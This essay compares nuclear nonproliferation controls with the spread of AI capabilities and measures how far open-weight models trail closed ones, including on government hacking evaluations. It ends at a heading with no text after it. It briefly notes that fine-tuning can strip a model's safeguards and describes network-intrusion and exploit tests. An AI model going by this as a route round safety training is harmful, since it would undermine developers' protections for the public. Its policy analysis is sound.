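# How fast AI capabilities spread, and which nonproliferation-style demands campaigns can still make

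## Fissile material in nuclear control, and what an AI system is made of

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons away from states and groups that do not have them. Governments and campaigners have worked at it since 1945, and for most of that time they have relied on the physical fact that building a nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. A chokepoint is a scarce input like these, controlled by few and needed by everyone who wants the end product.

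Many people who worry about advanced AI have looked to nuclear control as a model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) recall in *AI and the A-bomb* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an AI version of the US nuclear regulator. But AI capabilities tend to reach other developers within months, through published methods, downloadable models and imitation of a stronger model's answers. Scholars dispute how far the nuclear comparison fits AI. A campaign that uses it needs to know at least what nuclear inspectors count and what there is to count in an AI system.

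### Why a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. Only a few materials, called fissile, can keep this going. The two that matter for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (The numbers mark isotopes, versions of an element that differ only in their count of neutrons.)

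Uranium is common in rock and soil, but only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't be used on its own for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier isotope drifts outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link hundreds or thousands of them. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upwards, and weapons designers prefer 90 percent or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009).

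A state that wants 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90 percent enriched form needs about 28 kg of enriched uranium. Producing that takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium if the enrichment plant's waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. A state that already makes reactor fuel can do this faster, because its engineers can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to produce weapons material.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it remains in the spent fuel. Reprocessing, which American scientists developed for their Second World War bomb programme, dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium. This separation is easier than enriching uranium because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the fuel is so radioactive that workers need thick shielding and remote-handling equipment.

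Both routes therefore require expensive industrial plant, which outsiders have a fair chance of noticing. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and reprocessing either give off detectable emissions or require large, observable infrastructure, whereas a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Inspectors have concentrated on the material for this reason. Centrifuge halls are harder to notice, though, because they are far more compact than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, and Iran built one inside a mountain.

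### How inspectors count it

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium (roughly half a litre of metal), 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent, which needs further enrichment first. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the amount a bomb must contain.

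Material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking, uses these numbers. The steps below come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, with invented figures for a plant that handles plutonium.

1. The plant's operator and the agency define a "material balance area", a zone where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Most plants are a single zone.
2. The operator measures all the plutonium in the zone. Say it comes to 120 kg.
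3. Over the following months the operator records each receipt and shipment, and the government reports them to the agency. Say 60 kg arrive and 50 kg leave.
4. The books now show what ought to be there: 120 + 60 − 50 = 130 kg.
5. The operator measures again and finds 128.5 kg. The missing 1.5 kg is "material unaccounted for".

Inspectors check the declared figures by weighing, sampling and counting. A gap does not prove theft. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies it should be zero, but where workers handle powders and liquids some discrepancy is normal, because no instrument is exact and material sticks in pipes. The handbook treats the gap as an estimate of how much someone might have taken. Measurement error makes that estimate a weak safeguard at big plants. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and its operators measure to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is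 one significant quantity. Cameras and seals therefore back up the bookkeeping.

Timing matters as much as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three months if it started with spent fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. The agency's standard criteria call for more frequent checks on material that is closer to being usable in a bomb. Inspectors also have to consider that an operator might falsify records, substitute dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another site during a visit.

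Experts disagree about the thresholds. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA made the same cut, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it lacks the money to do so. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes a harsher criticism, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut by a factor of about eight. The critics may well be right about the physics, but they are disputing where to set the threshold on a scale that everyone accepts and that means the same thing in every country, kilograms of material.

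### What treaties and campaigns asked for

The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NPT Tutorial* explains that the five may not transfer their weapons or help others to acquire them, while all other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of their civil nuclear material. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but other members have long accused them of neglecting this.

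Export controls cover the equipment. In the 1970s supplier countries drew up "trigger lists" of items, such as reprocessing plants and their specialised parts, whose sale requires IAEA safeguards on the material involved. Later guidelines from the Nuclear Suppliers Group also cover dual-use goods and software. According to a copy published by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), the guidelines say suppliers should refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that is outside the treaty or in breach of its obligations under it.

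Campaigners often made simpler demands that would fit on a placard. The American freeze movement of the early 1980s called on the United States and the Soviet Union to both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A ban on explosive tests was an older demand, and it is practical to monitor because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and releases radioactive particles that distant stations can detect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all such tests but has never entered into force. A proposed cut-off treaty would end the production of fissile material for weapons. It has been on the agenda of the UN Conference on Disarmament for many years, but the Union of Concerned Scientists explains that it has made little progress because governments disagree about verification and about which materials and plants to include.

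So a demand could stall for decades even when the material could be counted. The chokepoint made a cut-off more or less possible to verify, but governments still had to want one.

### How well it worked

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although the technology is more than eighty years old. They are the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The estimate rests partly on how much fissile material each state seems to have produced.

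It is harder to say how much the chokepoint contributed. Allison and Herzog attribute the agency's success in catching violators to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material and the visibility of the plants. But they also cite research showing that proliferation takes willingness as well as opportunity, and many states with the opportunity have lacked the will. Japan, for example, has separated tonnes of plutonium but has not built a bomb. Alliances, treaties and lack of interest also helped limit proliferation.

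Nuclear control has also failed in instructive ways. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret programme, which they had largely missed because they had been checking the sites that Iraq declared. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, extracted plutonium from the fuel of its reactor at Yongbyon, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya through his network.

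Khan's customers mostly bought drawings, components and know-how, the parts of a nuclear programme that are easiest to copy or move. Export controls contained these much less well than safeguards contained declared uranium. Even after buying designs, Libya never got a working enrichment plant and gave up in 2003, and Iran needed years to build up its centrifuges.

Iran is also the current test of the accounting system, which works only if inspectors can get in. The IAEA last estimated Iran's most worrying stockpile, uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, at 440.9 kg, or about ten significant quantities. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency cannot establish where the material is now or how much remains, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has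 also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that nobody from the agency has seen. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it does not know the plant's exact location.

On the whole, controls on fissile material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. Such a delay is still very valuable to a campaign, since each year left time for diplomacy.

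### What an AI system is made of

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models and their close relatives. A large language model is a long calculation that takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Repeating this step produces an essay or a computer program.

Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random. A computer runs the model on a passage of text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, human judgements and problems with checkable answers. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model.

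Compute is the amount of calculation involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight per token, and running the finished model takes two. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as thirty billion such answers, and a person who obtains the file afterwards doesn't have to repeat it.

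Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Others release open weights, which anyone may download. Klyman and Piliero describe how cheaply a user can then use "fine-tuning", a short round of extra training on new data, to remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. They also observed in 2024 that many models one generation behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day) were already free to download.

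A rival can reproduce some of a model's capabilities without obtaining the file that holds its weights. In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

The ingredients of a new model differ a good deal in how easily a rival can reproduce them.

| Ingredient | Can a rival copy it? |
|---|---|
| Chips | No. Each one has to come out of a specialised factory, and two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. |
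| Data | Mostly yes. Much of it is public text, and private collections are files like any other. |
| Methods | Yes, once someone publishes or leaks them, though making them work takes skill. |
| Staff | No, but people change employers and teach others what they know. |

Of AI's ingredients, chips are the most like uranium. Klyman and Piliero treat both as finite physical inputs, and estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The table leaves out the finished weights, which are a product of all four ingredients and the easiest to copy.

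### Moving 25 kg of uranium and copying a file

An insider at an enrichment plant who wanted to pass on one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium would have to remove 28 kg of metal. That is only about a litre and a half, but the plant would then have 28 kg less than its records show it should have, and the next stocktaking should reveal the gap. The recipient would have material for perhaps one weapon and could not turn it into material for two. If the police found the metal, they could take it back, leaving the recipient with none.

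Suppose an insider at an AI company has access to a model with one trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The company would still have its model, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Security staff might notice that much data leaving the network, but they would have to notice it during the transfer. By the next day the recipient could have made ten more copies, and police who seized one could not tell how many others existed. If the company publishes the weights itself, people can download them without an insider's help.

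The recipient still needs hardware. Just holding 2 terabytes in working memory takes 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, or a few servers' worth. Training a model of that size from scratch takes thousands of chips.

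## Five questions that decide whether a demand can be enforced

People who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous still disagree about whether governments should control it the way they control uranium. Their arguments are about AI policy in general, but they depend on practical facts that a campaigner can check for any single rule, such as who holds what the rule would control and whether anyone could take it back. Five questions cover most of these facts.

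### The dispute over the nuclear model

Supporters of nonproliferation for AI often focus on terrorists. They argue that superpowers can deter one another, but that every state has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. Governments already restrict the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, including fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons. Supporters want states to treat high-end AI chips similarly by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, using features that report a chip's location, and going after smugglers.

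A policy with that aim could succeed without slowing the United States or China at all, as long as no terrorist group got hold of a large computing cluster. Chemical controls also offer a precedent. Governments restrict precursors even though many are ordinary industrial goods, far more common than plutonium.

Critics doubt that chips are scarce enough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Chips come closest, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own, and better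 algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

According to the same essay, AI's strategic value rises by degrees. Even a crude, old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, whereas a second-best AI model is only somewhat less useful than the best. If a freely available model that trails the frontier is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, keeping the best models scarce doesn't restrict them much.

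Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a line between civil and military use. The United States relies on that line in its arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Most AI developers are also private. In 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models, and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero somewhat overstate how sharply nuclear technology differs from AI in having a line between civil and military use, since some civil nuclear plants can also produce weapons material. Still, an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent knows that something is probably wrong, and no measurement of an AI model gives as clear a warning.

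Supporters can reply that smuggling is a reason to track chips better, and that nuclear controls were worth having even though A. Q. Khan's network evaded them. The critics concede part of this. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up, and that a future superintelligence might make AI's value all-or-nothing after all. Klyman and Piliero agree that governments can limit who has the computing power to train advanced models, but argue that the finished models will spread regardless.

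Much of the disagreement is about what a delay is worth, which depends on the rule. Limits on who may buy ten thousand chips and on who may publish a training method both count as nonproliferation, but the chip limit is easier to enforce because customs officers can inspect shipments.

### The questions

1. Does the forbidden act need something scarce and countable? If it does, a government can watch the input and doesn't have to catch the act itself. Scarcity alone isn't enough. Skilled weapon designers are scarce, but no inspector can take stock of what they know.

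2. How few actors must comply, and whose law reaches them? The relevant number is everyone able to commit the act, which grows as the act gets cheaper. Jurisdiction can matter more than numbers. Fifty companies in one country may be easier to bind than three governments, because companies have to obey courts.

3. Can anyone see a breach in time and tell it apart from permitted activity? "In time" means early enough to do something about it, which is why the IAEA sets its inspection schedule by how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon. The missing line between civil and military AI causes trouble here. An inspector could count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether they were modelling proteins for a medicine or for a toxin.

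4. Can one breach be undone? Police can recover stolen metal, but nobody can recall a published file. Where breaches are reversible, a rule remains useful even if people break it fairly often. Where they are irreversible, it may fail the first time one person breaks it, so everyone able to break it has to comply every time.

5. How long must the rule hold to be worth its cost? Keeping a software flaw secret is worthwhile if the secret lasts until users have installed the repair, perhaps a few weeks. Other rules have to hold for as long as anyone wants the forbidden thing. The gradual value of AI matters here, because a restriction on the best models protects less and less as the freely available ones improve. The cost includes all the harmless work that the rule prevents.

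### Lasting, time-buying and unenforceable demands

The answers support three verdicts rather than a total score, because one bad answer can make a demand unenforceable or make no difference.

A lasting demand is one that governments can still enforce after the capability is widely available. It may not depend on scarcity at all. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how closely their forces could operate, whatever ships they had, and Klyman and Piliero think this made it more durable as technology changed. A lasting demand does need an identifiable actor whom a law or treaty can reach, and breaches that others can see. It also helps if each breach does limited damage or is reversible.

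A time-buying demand delays the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it. It typically relies on an input that is scarce for now, or on few people yet being able to commit an irreversible breach. Its value depends mostly on what people do with the delay. A year's head start is much more valuable if defenders use it to build defences than if they wait to see what happens.

A demand is unenforceable if nobody can see, attribute or undo a breach of it. Campaigners sometimes make such demands anyway, to state a principle or shift opinion, and may have good reasons, but they shouldn't count on the rule to slow the spread of AI capabilities.

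None of these verdicts predicts whether governments will agree to a demand.

### A fissile material cut-off

The proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons would cover a material that inspectors already count. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have already renounced such production, so a cut-off would newly restrict only the nine nuclear-armed states. But no court can compel any of the nine, and each would have to consent.

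Under a fissile material cut-off treaty, inspectors would have to check that closed plants stayed closed and that working plants produced only for permitted purposes, and also look for secret plants. Kile and Kelley (2012), in *Verifying a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, reported an emerging consensus that existing safeguards provided a basis for doing all this. They worried more about access, because nuclear-armed states would need to accept new inspection agreements and open former military plants without revealing weapons secrets. The Bush administration proposed a draft treaty in 2006 with no verification procedures because it believed effective verification was impossible, a position the Obama administration later dropped. For declared plants, Kile and Kelley have the better case, since the work would resemble what the IAEA already does. Secret plants are harder to detect, as the agency's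 trouble locating Iran's plant at Isfahan shows.

Nuclear material would still be recoverable after a breach. Inspectors who found illicit material could seal it, and a state could dilute highly enriched uranium back to reactor grade.

The cut-off does worse on cost and duration. It would have to hold indefinitely, and most versions don't cover existing stocks. The Arms Control Association cites an estimate that the world held about 1,340 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2015, enough for 76,000 simple weapons, plus about 520 tonnes of separated plutonium. Many states without nuclear weapons argue that a ban on new production would hardly affect how many weapons the biggest powers could build, because existing stocks are so large.

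Even so, this is a lasting demand. Although knowledge of enrichment has already spread to many countries, inspectors could still enforce a cut-off because they would be checking plants and material.

Governments have nevertheless failed to agree on one for more than thirty years. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to call for a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee to draft it in 1995, but NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* records that the committee never began work. The conference has 65 members and works by consensus, so any member can block negotiations. Pakistan has done so repeatedly, arguing that a ban covering only future production would lock in India's larger stockpile. China and Russia caused further delay by asking for parallel talks on weapons in space.

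By 2022 the conference's own work plan acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The arguments have barely changed since. *Arms control crossroads*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, repeats the objection that a treaty covering only new production would make existing inequalities permanent. According to *Strat View 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Pakistani think tank CISS, the American representative has complained at the conference that China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on production for weapons.

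Supporters got part of what they wanted without a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and the Arms Control Association reported in 2024 that China was widely believed to have stopped around 1990. But the treaty campaign of the 1990s can't take much credit for this, because Britain stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1963 and the United States stopped making weapons plutonium in 1987. These countries probably stopped because they had enough material. Pakistan, which thinks it needs more, was still producing it.

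The obstacle was a country that expected to lose from the rule and could veto it. A campaign should therefore find out early who would lose from its demand and whether they can block it in the forum where the decision will be made.

### The secret of the hydrogen bomb

Governments have tried to contain nuclear knowledge as well as material. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, explain that the rule covers even a student who works out a design independently.

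The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and said that everything came from unclassified sources. When the magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, officials offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

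In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, federal judge Warren (1979) temporarily banned publication of the disputed passages. He accepted that some of the information was already public but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail, though the country would still need large industry and good scientists because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had not fully accounted for how the neutrons from one fission could set off further fissions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

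Warren answered that time itself can be decisive, even if, as the magazine's side could say, other countries would get the bomb eventually. He pointed to Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War. The possible mistakes were also unequal, because a court could later correct the wrongful silencing of a magazine but nobody could correct a thermonuclear war. This remains a good argument for delay, provided that the rule can actually achieve it.

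The ban achieved little. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several more threatened to. The government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, and Morland's article appeared that November. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* reports that the secret eventually reached the internet and even children's textbooks.

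Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Officials have to indicate which information they want to ban, and that tells readers where to look. Prosecuting someone for stealing plutonium doesn't carry a similar risk, because it doesn't produce more plutonium.

The secrecy rule does badly on nearly every question. Publishing a design takes no scarce material, and nobody can undo it. Anyone with enough training and patience might work out the design, including people whom American law doesn't reach, and much of the work looks like ordinary physics. Requiring people with security clearances to keep quiet can delay the spread of the design, but a demand that outsiders never work it out is unenforceable, because a foreign laboratory could do so without anyone noticing.

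It is hard to tell how much secrecy delayed the spread of the hydrogen bomb before 1979. Warren observed that only five countries had the bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test, and took this as evidence that the information was not so easy to obtain. But by Warren's own account, a country also needed the industry to build one, so a lack of industry may have kept the number small more than secrecy did.

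The nuclear record therefore contrasts less with AI than either side of the dispute tends to suggest. Nuclear controls limited the spread of material fairly well but the spread of knowledge poorly. In 1976, after designing an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips concluded that the government had to put stronger safeguards on plutonium.

Zhang and Henderson think that the "born secret" rule could apply to AI models that reproduce weapon designs. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter the model's answers. Filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are public, and if the weights contain the secret, "you can't take it back". Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on measures further downstream.

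## Measuring how long a capability stays with a few developers

AI developers catch up with one another in months, whereas the hydrogen bomb took decades to spread. A campaign needs a rough estimate of this lag, because a rule that binds only the leading companies can contain a capability only until someone else has it. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers measure and how.

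Researchers usually compare closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, with open-weight models. The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given level and the first open-weight model to match it. Most of the leading closed models are American and most of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so people often treat the lag as the gap between the two countries as well, although the two gaps are close rather than identical.

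### Subtracting the dates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four steps.

1. Choose a score. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a testing company's estimate of general capability that draws on many separate tests.
2. Note the open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026.
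3. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. This was Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released on 1 September.
4. Subtract the dates. The lag is 64 days.

On 3 December the same calculation gave 93 days, 29 more than before, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the meantime. The figure grows by a day every day until a new open-weight leader comes out, and then it drops. If each new leader arrives 60 days behind and a new one comes out every 60 days, the figure climbs from 60 days to 120 before it falls back, and averages 90, so someone could honestly quote any of these three numbers.

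The lag also depends on the end date. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and counting to that day gives 52 days. That is the right date for measuring when Chinese companies can build a capability, but the later date, when the weights were released, is the right one for measuring when anybody can download and alter it. Developers sometimes delay the weights on purpose. In August 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

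Raschka found lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in summer 2026. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months, and an American ban on publishing weights would not cover the best ones.

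### General capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. Both figures are based on its Capabilities Index. Individual tests soon stop distinguishing between models because the models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, which lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test.

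To get the four-month average, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the average to six months. Raschka's method also compares best estimates, so six months is the fairer figure to compare with its result.

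The gap in points looks larger than four months would suggest. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The generous rule explains part of the discrepancy, and the frontier's uneven progress probably explains another part. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and no closed model beat it by much until November, so an open-weight model that scores slightly higher than GPT-5 counts as level with the frontier of November.

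The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own figures. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the best open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and tested it in mathematics, science and software. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

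*美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and at times by about four. That average lag is longer than the three months for open-weight models in general, partly because the early open-weight leaders were American.

### Hacking

Several of the most detailed measurements concern hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports two kinds of test.

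The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

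The second kind was a simulated network that the model had to break into and cross without help. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about where Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders.

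Together these tests gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of four months. The two governments used largely different tests, so it is reassuring that they picked the same closed model as the nearest equivalent.

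Later results are less clear-cut. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared the two models on three new networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. A steady lag means that open-weight models improve about as fast as closed ones, and the models people could download had become much more dangerous in the meantime.

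All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, but a campaign usually wants to know how long today's closed models will stay ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the hardest network to date in every completed run. Until an open-weight model can do the same, nobody can calculate a lag for that capability, and the averages leave it out.

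### Why the estimates disagree

A model can score higher on a public test because its training text happened to contain the answers, or because its developer built practice tasks that closely resemble the questions. A study posted on an online forum in 2026 tried to measure this effect with nine public and eight private tests. It set thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed the same threshold. Across about 110 such lags, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

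Preparation is probably only part of the reason for the difference. The private tests covered different subjects, and all the tests the study classed as reasoning were private. People who run private tests also tend to use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Still, the public and private results followed a similar trend over time, so public tests are probably better evidence of whether the gap is growing than of how big it is.

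CAISI found the same pattern in a single model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

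The measured gap depends on a test's difficulty as well as its secrecy. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether models can build working attacks on the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21, GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57. But on school mathematics competitions, every model in CAISI's comparison scored 95 percent or more, so someone who measured the gap with those competitions would conclude that it had closed.

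The lag also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on AISI's short tasks and by nearly seven on a long one. A campaign worried about AI that carries out whole attacks unaided should use the long-task figure, even though it is based on fewer tests.

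Every lag above starts when a company released a closed model or when testers got access to it, so the lags also leave out the time the company already had the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They put the delay between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding those 114 days to Kimi K3's 95-day lag would more than double it. That overstates the correction, since Chinese companies also need time between training and release, but the leading companies have almost certainly been further ahead in private than the public dates suggest.

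Epoch AI accepts that its four-month estimate is too low, because developers prepare models for public tests and keep some models unreleased. A smaller error leads to an overestimate, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and a determined attacker would.

### Is the gap closing?

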